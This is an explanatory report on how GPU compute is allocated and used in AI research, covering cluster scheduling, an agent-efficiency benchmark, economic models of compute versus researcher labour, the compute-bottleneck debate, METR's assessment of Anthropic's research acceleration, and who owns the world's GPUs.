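The scheduler could start a large job sooner by spreading it across more servers, but the job then ran less efficiently. Jobs using 16 GPUs kept them busy 44% of the time on two servers and 29% on eight. A researcher could therefore lose more time during the run than they had saved in the queue.

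Failed jobs lengthened the cycle too. About 17% of the jobs failed, and they used 18% of the GPU time. Many stopped within a minute or two because of simple mistakes, so a researcher might wait much longer for the GPUs than the job lasted. Jeon and colleagues suggested trying each job on a single GPU first, which would catch many of these mistakes using little GPU time.

Users themselves stopped another 14% of the jobs, which had used 38% of the GPU time. Some of that time was probably well spent, because stopping an experiment once it has given a clear answer is good research practice.

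### Who gets the GPUs inside a laboratory

Researchers at a large AI company also have to persuade managers that their experiments deserve GPUs. Every one to two months, Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects to allocate compute. Chen told Core Memory that people try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, and that the hardest decisions are about projects the company can't support at all.

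Some of those decisions have caused disputes. OpenAI's researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. The report is based partly on interviews with ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas properly. Teams working on image and video models felt neglected.

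Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026. People close to him said the company had refused requests for more compute and staff to study how models could keep learning from new data. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki doubted the scientific approach and thought language models were more promising.

Chen rejected the wider charge and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute. Both accounts could be true, since a company can spend most of its compute on research while giving very little to some research projects. The dispute over Tworek's project also shows why a refusal doesn't always mean that compute was allocated badly. When proposals need more GPUs than a company has, managers have to reject some good ideas along with the bad ones, and they can't know which are which.

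Paying users compete with researchers for the same chips. When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, demand exceeded its capacity. In a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company moved "a bunch of compute" from research to the product, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". This is the clearest documented case of a laboratory taking GPUs from its researchers to serve customers, though Gizmodo doesn't report how many GPUs OpenAI moved or how much research the move delayed. Brockman was also making the case for buying more compute, so he had a reason to stress the harm to research.

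Compute can also move the other way, as DeepSeek's did at night. A larger budget may not end this competition. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but Brockman expected demand to outgrow even the company's most ambitious plans.

### Busy GPUs and unneeded experiments

AI agents now run many experiments, and they can waste GPU time even when nobody else is competing for it. In November 2026 Pakhomov and colleagues published ComputeWise, a benchmark that measures how long an agent takes to reach a correct answer with the GPUs it has.

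The GPUs are simulated. When an agent launches a training run, the software finds a recording of the same run and replays it at its original pace, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the recorded numbers. The researchers therefore know the right answer in advance, and they could make hundreds of test runs that would have been far too expensive on real hardware.

ComputeWise has nine tasks. In three, the agent must produce a complete table of results, so it has to run every job. In the other six, it must make a decision using a stated rule, so an early result can make later jobs unnecessary. The agent has eight GPUs in one task and four in each of the others.

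Across eight models working without help, 52% of GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%. The median time to a correct answer was 1.44 times that of a careful schedule, and about a quarter of runs took at least twice as long as the schedule.

Most of the idle time came from starting jobs in a bad order. In one task, 40 evaluations share four GPUs, and one evaluation takes 8.1 hours. If the agent starts that evaluation first, all 40 can finish in about nine hours. But the instructions list it 36th, and an agent that works down the list leaves three GPUs idle while the long evaluation finishes.

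The task with the most unneeded work is to choose which of nine optimisers, the methods that adjust a model's weights during training, to adopt. To pass, training with a candidate must take no more than 25% longer than with the current method and reach a loss at least 0.005 lower after 1,000 steps. The files provide 50 training runs, five for each candidate and five for the current method.

Eight of the nine candidates fail within their first half hour. Making the decision takes only ten complete runs and the first few minutes of eight more, which use 15.4 GPU-hours, compared with 70.6 for all 50 runs. A careful schedule finishes in 4.0 hours, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end and took 19.0 hours. It reached the right answer and kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time. The tokens cost about $2, and the GPU time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices.

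The careful schedule keeps its GPUs busy about 97% of the time, so device activity barely distinguishes it from a run that took almost five times as long. This schedule has an unfair advantage, because it depends on knowing in advance which optimiser will pass. A schedule that gives every optimiser all five runs, but stops each run as soon as it fails the rule, would take 6.5 hours. Opus still took nearly three times that long.

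Telling agents to keep every GPU busy helped them run jobs but not decide which jobs to run. GPUs spent less time idle while jobs were ready, but unneeded work rose from 21% of GPU time to 26%. A job scheduler had a similar effect, with unneeded work rising to 25%.

Pakhomov and colleagues then built a harness, a program that controls how an agent works. Before any job starts, the agent writes a plan in which it quotes the decision rule, estimates how long each job will take and explains what each job is for. It also identifies the checks that could rule out each candidate using the least GPU time. The harness runs those checks first and wakes the agent when a result needs judging. If the agent rejects a candidate, the harness cancels that candidate's remaining jobs.

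In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find which methods of compressing a model's KV cache kept its scores within two points of the original. Thirty minutes in, one method scored 59.96, more than two points below the original's 62.42. The agent rejected it seven seconds later, and the program cancelled three of the method's jobs, including the 8.1-hour evaluation. The run took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for a run without help.

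Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the extra time beyond the careful schedules. It removed about 90% with three Claude models, 63% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 48% with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Many of its failures came from bad plans. In one task with 49 possible training runs, 17 of 48 plans led the agent to do all 49, although 24 could be enough. In another task, every plan's estimate for the longest job was too low.

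The researchers tried 28 realistic task designs and kept nine, partly because agents wasted time on those nine and simple fixes did not help. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how efficiently AI agents do research in general. The researchers also adjusted the harness on the same nine tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

No agent ran on real GPUs, but the researchers checked 194 of the jobs on real H200s. The recorded timings led to the same decisions, although a newer version of the training software changed the answer to one task. The tasks also list the possible experiments in advance. People exploring a new idea have to invent them as they go, which makes unneeded work much harder to define.

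Training jobs can waste GPU time by running long after most of the improvement is over. Jeon and colleagues found that successful jobs at Microsoft spent an average of 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement in training loss. Three quarters of these jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest loss in the first 40% of the planned training. This suggests that researchers could have stopped many jobs much earlier.

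That finding rests on the roughly 2,500 jobs, out of more than 96,000, whose logs recorded the loss, and it predates today's large language models. It could also only be calculated in hindsight, because nobody knows a run's lowest loss until the run is over. Training for the last 0.1% reduction in loss is mostly wasted time in a rough first test, but it can decide the result when a researcher is comparing two designs whose losses differ by 0.05%.

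### Why some idle capacity speeds up research

Even if every experiment is necessary, a full cluster can slow research down. Suppose a team shares ten nodes, and each experiment occupies one node for eight hours on average. With random arrivals and job lengths, as in the earlier example of a single machine, the average wait is

wait = P / (n × (1 − u)) × average job length,

where n is the number of nodes, u is the share of time they are busy and P is the probability that a new job finds all of them occupied. At 90% utilisation P is 0.67, so the average wait is 0.67 job lengths, or 5.4 hours.

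| Utilisation | Average wait | Wait plus running time | Experiments finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 8.1 hours | 15 |
| 70% | 35 minutes | 8.6 hours | 21 |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 9.6 hours | 24 |
| 90% | 5.4 hours | 13.4 hours | 27 |
| 95% | 13 hours | 21 hours | 28.5 |
| 98% | 37 hours | 45 hours | 29.4 |

Raising GPU utilisation from 90% to 98% gives the team 9% more results a day, but each result takes more than three times as long to arrive. A researcher who needs each result before choosing the next experiment could complete about 54 experiments in a 30-day month at 90%, but only 16 at 98%.

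The higher utilisation may still be worthwhile if the experiments don't depend on each other. A team testing 200 combinations of settings mainly wants the whole batch to finish soon, and idle nodes delay it.

Real clusters, such as Princeton's, often have longer waits than those in the table because some jobs need several GPUs or nodes at once. Idle capacity shortens the queue only if the scheduler can assign it to the next job.

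### The hardware lottery

Available hardware can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures when they are poorly suited to the hardware and software available.

Researchers had developed most of the methods behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Progress came after researchers began using GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

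GPUs and TPUs may put research ideas that don't suit them at a disadvantage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs because they use operations those chips handle badly. A new chip can cost $30 million to $80 million and take two to three years to develop, so manufacturers have good reason to build for models people already use.

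The best objection to these examples is that they don't show whether an idea failed because of the hardware or because it was a bad idea. Capsule networks might have failed on any hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how AI would have developed with different chips. The neural network example is stronger, because the same family of ideas did much better once the hardware changed, but researchers also had much more data by then.

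Research also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can create a market for chips that don't exist yet by writing algorithms for them. Nvidia's Tensor Cores show how far a manufacturer will redesign its chips once a method is popular. Such redesigns help ideas that already have many users more than they help new ones.

The hardware lottery doesn't necessarily slow research overall. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that suitable hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that work well now, even if it delays methods that might eventually work better. The paper suggests that chips built for transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

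Utilisation targets can make this bias worse. If a new design reaches an MFU of 10% where a standard model reaches 40%, the same amount of arithmetic takes four times as many GPU-hours. A manager who allocates GPUs by MFU would reject the new design before anyone knew how well it learned. Sometimes MFU is low only because the design lacks suitable software. AI systems that write GPU kernels could make such designs easier to test, but an idea that needs a different kind of chip would still be at a disadvantage.

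## Whether more compute speeds up frontier research

A lab that recovers idle GPU time can run more experiments, but it has the same number of people to think of them and study the results. How much this speeds up its research depends on how far compute can make up for a shortage of researchers.

### Compute and labour as research inputs

Economists often model such questions with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that combines two inputs into a single output. For research, it combines compute (K) and labour (L) into a research input (F):

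F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight of compute, γ, is between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes. A team that is short of researchers can largely make up for it with more compute, for example by testing 200 combinations of settings instead of having someone work out which five are promising. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra compute achieves little without people to use it. For example, a team with ideas for ten experiments a week gains little from GPUs that could run 100.

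Suppose compute has a weight of 0.6 and a laboratory gets 1.25 times as much usable compute, for example by raising its MFU from 40% to 50%. If its labour stays the same, research input grows by the factors in the second column.

| Elasticity | 1.25 times the compute | 10 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.15 | 5.6 | No limit |

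The elasticity hardly matters for the smaller gain, because near the starting point 1% more compute adds about 0.6% to research input at any elasticity. The results diverge only when one input has grown much faster than the other. With ten times the compute, they differ almost fourfold depending on the elasticity, and at an elasticity of 0.3 the laboratory already has nearly all the benefit that compute alone can bring.

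The weight matters more for an ordinary utilisation gain. With an elasticity of 1, a 25% increase in compute adds 14% at a weight of 0.6 and 11% at a weight of 0.45. The 0.6 is only an illustration. A company that balances its spending well would have a weight equal to compute's share of its research budget. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the extreme case, in which experiment compute is the only input that counts. With that assumption, a 25% increase in compute adds the full 25%.

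More research input doesn't speed up progress by the same percentage. Growth models usually connect the two like this:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, 14% more research input makes algorithms improve only 7% faster.

The extra speed also fades if φ is below 1, which means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, because a laboratory that works faster reaches the harder problems sooner. If its inputs otherwise keep growing as before, a one-off gain leaves its algorithms permanently ahead of where they would have been, but they eventually improve at the old rate. For example, if the lead settles at 14% and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the laboratory is about six weeks ahead. That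 lead is useful in a race between companies, but the laboratory would have to keep finding new compute to widen it each year.

### What four laboratories' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted, and looked at how that mix changed with prices. They did not observe how much research each company got done.

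Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. A company that uses six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to compute prices has an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of about 2.58, while a company that doesn't change its mix has an elasticity of zero.

The basic version of the model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the laboratory's largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

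The same events can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 36 times as much of it per employee. This strong response implies an elasticity of about 2.6. Over the same period, the company's largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. An experiment near that size now costs 25 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only about a third as many per employee as before. That is a much smaller cut than the price rise would suggest, as if the company had no good replacement for such experiments, and it implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

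The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near frontier scale or can learn enough from small ones. Whitfill and Wu don't settle this. They have better data for the version of their analysis that leaves out the size of training runs. But adding the size changed their estimate greatly, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

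That last assumption is especially problematic for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Epoch AI found that final runs take up a minority of R&D compute. This doesn't refute the assumption, since a different ratio wouldn't bias the estimate if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

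The simulated standard errors are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, so the second is compatible with an elasticity of about 0.7. With that elasticity and a weight of 0.6, unlimited compute would multiply research input more than eightfold, whereas with an elasticity of zero it would add nothing.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

The elasticity has attracted attention mainly because it bears on whether AI systems that can do researchers' work could keep speeding up AI research without more chips. Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop them, since testing ideas requires GPUs.

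It supported this with an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research has a similar elasticity, there is a limit to how much even an infinite supply of researchers could achieve. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, the limit is

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

An elasticity of 0.7 limits the speed-up to between five and six times. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, cites economic estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87, which give limits from about 2 to 100 times. A small change in the elasticity changes the limit greatly because the calculation moves one input so far from its present level.

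Forethought thinks this is a poor use of the estimates. They usually come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and the bottleneck argument extends them over several factors of ten. Most also describe effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful, and the elasticity tends to rise towards 1. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

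Factory data are also much more useful for estimating the effect of adding workers than the effect of having smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times. Able researchers can design better experiments and stop bad ones early, and there is no real equivalent to this in a washing-machine factory.

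Forethought's other main argument is that researchers need experiments rather than GPU-hours. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, need few large experiments. Forethought concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, and that limited compute may not slow an acceleration much until its late stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that, without more hardware, software improvements within a year could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

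The argument about experiments is weaker if progress depends on experiments near frontier scale. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a given model also makes the company's largest run more powerful, so, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of experiments it can run at that moving frontier doesn't change. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress.

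The historical reply counts strongly against an elasticity of zero but less strongly against a moderate value, because the laboratories hired many more researchers in the same years, which could have hidden part of a slowdown. It also depends on measured algorithmic progress coming from research rather than from the growth of training runs.

Forethought also finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This is a judgement informed by conversations, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit. The manufacturing figure is no better evidence about AI laboratories. But most of this dispute is irrelevant to a company that wants to recover a fifth or a quarter more compute, because the CES example gives similar results at every value under discussion.

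### Algorithmic gains that grow with compute

Compute may also contribute to progress that people usually credit to ideas. One study estimated that, because of better algorithms, pre-training a model to a given level of performance took one 22,000th as much arithmetic in 2023 as in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

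Researchers started with a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to only about 76.

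Comparing models of different sizes revealed the missing progress. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a correction that led developers to train models of a given size on more text, contributes another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two improvements that depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

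Part of the "algorithmic progress" that analysts credit to research may be a return on larger training runs, and that part would slow down if compute stopped growing. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a developer kept using the same modern design while its compute grew at that rate, its measured advantage over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, even if nobody invented anything, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would not rise.

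It also weakens Forethought's argument from history. Growing training runs might have sustained algorithmic progress by making a few old inventions more valuable, even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. A laboratory that tests new designs on small models may also discard one whose advantage appears only in large models.

It is less clear how often an improvement's effect depends on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements that developers had made to transformers since 2017, the effect was about the same at every model size they tried. Ordinary refinements of that kind can therefore be tested on small models. The case for large experiments is strongest for rare design changes, which are also the hardest for researchers to predict.

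The estimate of 352 is also uncertain. It extrapolates to 2023 from a scaling comparison whose largest model had 29 million weights, which is a very wide range, and it is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. The reconstruction stops before reasoning models and recent advances in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

A rival explanation is that developers have found better training data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and better data could help explain why their total falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. In one large comparison they cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but the best new one was credited with a tenfold gain. Patel and Han, whom they also cite, argued in September 2026 that progress in pre-training comes mostly from data.

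If that is right, larger training runs explain less of past progress. Research would still need compute, because developers use models to filter and write training text, and they usually test whether a dataset is better by training on it. It is unclear whether small tests are enough to choose between datasets, since the benefit of good data could also grow with scale.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

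The closest outside look at research speed inside a leading AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving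 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

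METR's finding is about training compute, so it doesn't show that a laboratory can research much faster without extra compute. Trying far more ideas takes more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them proportionally more GPUs.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% reduces AI's share to 44%.

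The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its experiment compute by that much. Epoch AI's estimates make a large increase plausible, because they imply that Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. However, that spending includes training runs, and it was already growing before the acceleration began. Chips have also been scarce, so the company may not have been able to buy as many as its researchers could use. If it bought the extra chips because AI had made researchers more productive, one could fairly credit AI with some of the chips' effect.

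How much faster the researchers must have become depends on whether compute growth also sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers the case where it did not. Overall progress combines better algorithms with larger training runs. If each normally contributes half and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

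If labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, tripling algorithmic progress through labour alone takes nine times the labour, so Cotra's range of two to three becomes four to nine. Had experiment compute grown in step with labour, two to three times the labour would have been enough. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A ninefold gain in labour is a demanding claim, since even a fourfold gain is large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would be as useful as having all technical staff fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings.

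*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR could not publish its reasons because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety work.

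METR's assessment is good evidence that something other than larger training runs has sped up Anthropic's research, but weak evidence about how additional GPUs affect research. AI assistance, staff numbers and R&D compute all changed during the same year, by amounts that are not public.

### When compute supplies the labour as well

In the CES example, compute and labour come from separate sources. But once AI systems do some of the research, a laboratory can also turn GPU-hours into labour by running more of those systems. Two theoretical papers from autumn 2026 analyse the effects of this change.

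In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish between compute used to train models, to run experiments and to run AI systems that do research. A shortage of any one could slow progress even if the others were plentiful. They estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff, each one-point rise in a model's capability score would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents was about 9%, although it had been rising.

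*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways that AI systems can contribute more to AI research. They can handle a larger share of research tasks, or they can need less compute for the tasks they already handle. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both. If AI systems needed less compute but could do no new tasks, the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. If they could do every task but still needed a lot of compute, the available chips could run too few of them to sustain the acceleration.

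For acceleration to become self-sustaining, each kind of improvement has to more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. The paper's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the tighter constraint. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. The model omits compute for experiments by design, so a shortage of that compute could prevent an acceleration that the model allows.

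Both papers imply that the elasticity matters more to the benefit of ordinary utilisation gains than the opening example suggests. Suppose AI has already multiplied a laboratory's research labour by ten while experiment compute has stayed the same, and the laboratory then recovers enough wasted GPU time to raise experiment compute 1.25-fold. With an initial weight of 0.6 on compute, research input rises by 25% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 14% at 1 and by about 6.5% at 2.58. When labour is plentiful, extra experiments are very valuable if labour and experiments are complements, but much less valuable if AI researchers can find ways to do without them.

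The laboratory could also use the recovered GPU time for both experiments and AI researchers. If AI did nearly all of the research labour, 25% more compute could run 25% more of each. Research input would then rise by 25%, however easily one could replace the other, because both would have grown in proportion. A company where people still do essential parts of the work would gain less. Better inference software also adds research labour, because it lets the same GPUs run more AI researchers.

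### Experiments with randomised compute budgets

All the evidence so far comes from companies that chose their own mix of staff and compute. A promising project may attract both, so it is hard to tell which one helped. If a laboratory assigned compute at random to similar teams, any difference in their results beyond chance would be due to compute.

A useful trial would have to give some teams far less compute than others, or far more. With a weight of 0.6 on compute, a team whose compute is halved would have 59%, 66% or 68% of its former research input at elasticities of substitution of 0.3, 1 and 2.58 respectively. Research results vary so much between teams that an experiment could hardly tell these apart. With a tenth of the compute, the figures would be 12%, 25% and 37%. Managers may be reluctant to maintain such large differences between teams for long.

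The laboratory could also vary labour by giving some teams more people or more AI assistance. If extra compute helped well-staffed teams much more than others, that would suggest compute and labour are complements. Whitfill and Wu had to infer the relationship between the two from prices.

Measuring the results would take compute too. Teams could submit their improvements, and the laboratory could test them in larger training runs to see how much compute each one saved. Small tests alone would favour teams whose ideas work on small models, and Gundlach and colleagues' results show how misleading that could be for a major change of design. The trial would have to last long enough for teams to adapt, since a team that loses most of its GPUs may get little done in the first week but run much better small experiments by the third month.

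A cheaper experiment could use decisions that companies already make. Managers who rank projects to allocate compute, as OpenAI's do, could approve the best proposals, reject the worst and choose randomly among those near the cut-off. This would measure the value of compute only for borderline projects, but those are most likely to receive any GPU time that the company frees up.

Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. These figures would show whether Anthropic's experiment compute grew as fast as Tadepalli supposes, but they would not isolate the effect of compute as a randomised trial could.

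## Who holds the GPUs and why they can stay scarce as efficiency rises

Managers choose which teams within a laboratory get GPUs. Access across companies depends on who owns the chips, who has rented them and on what terms. Using GPUs more efficiently doesn't necessarily leave more of them for others, because it makes output cheaper, which can attract enough new demand to fill the freed capacity.

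### Owning, renting and being able to use compute

The company that owns a GPU is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, probably used about as much compute as Google DeepMind.

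A company may also have ordered chips that nobody can use yet. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.07 million GPUs in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems in July 2026. Operators were running just under 5% of them and installing another 15%, while the remaining 80% had only been announced.

The index relies on public disclosures and probably misses many working chips. Epoch AI thinks Blackwell chips supplied most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. That would take more than 350,000 of these chips, over three times as many as were recorded in the index as running worldwide.

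Signed contracts do not guarantee computing capacity either. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) analyses the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. About $213.8 billion of the company's computing arrangements depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Anthropic expected to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

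### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres need time to install them. Epoch AI assumed a delay of one quarter, so it counted only chips sold by the end of September. With a delay of two quarters, the total would be about 12 million.

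The estimate for OpenAI, 1.7 million, is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models and using their power needs. It got a similar answer by dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $16 billion in 2025, by plausible prices per GPU-hour. On this estimate, OpenAI used between 11% and 14% of the world's operating compute, depending on the installation delay. Including the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's total by around a quarter.

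The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI laboratories and other work, such as ranking Instagram posts. In September 2026, Epoch AI published ranges for all five developers it considers best supplied.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
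| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. That agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five used less than half of the world's compute. If installation takes two quarters, however, the five used about 51%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI such as recommendation systems and biology models.

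The leaders' share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total between them, and both keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the total keeps tripling each year. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% after five.

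That can't continue for long, because once the two companies hold most of the compute, they can grow only as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its annual investment, which was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

### How companies obtain GPUs

The largest developers get most of their compute through contracts lasting several years. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Such a contract secures supply, but the buyer must still pay if demand falls.

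A customer who needs GPUs for less time can reserve a block of them for a fixed period. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists terms from one month to five years. With on-demand rental, the customer pays by the hour, with no commitment, and stops when the work is done. This suits an experiment that lasts an afternoon, but only if a GPU is free.

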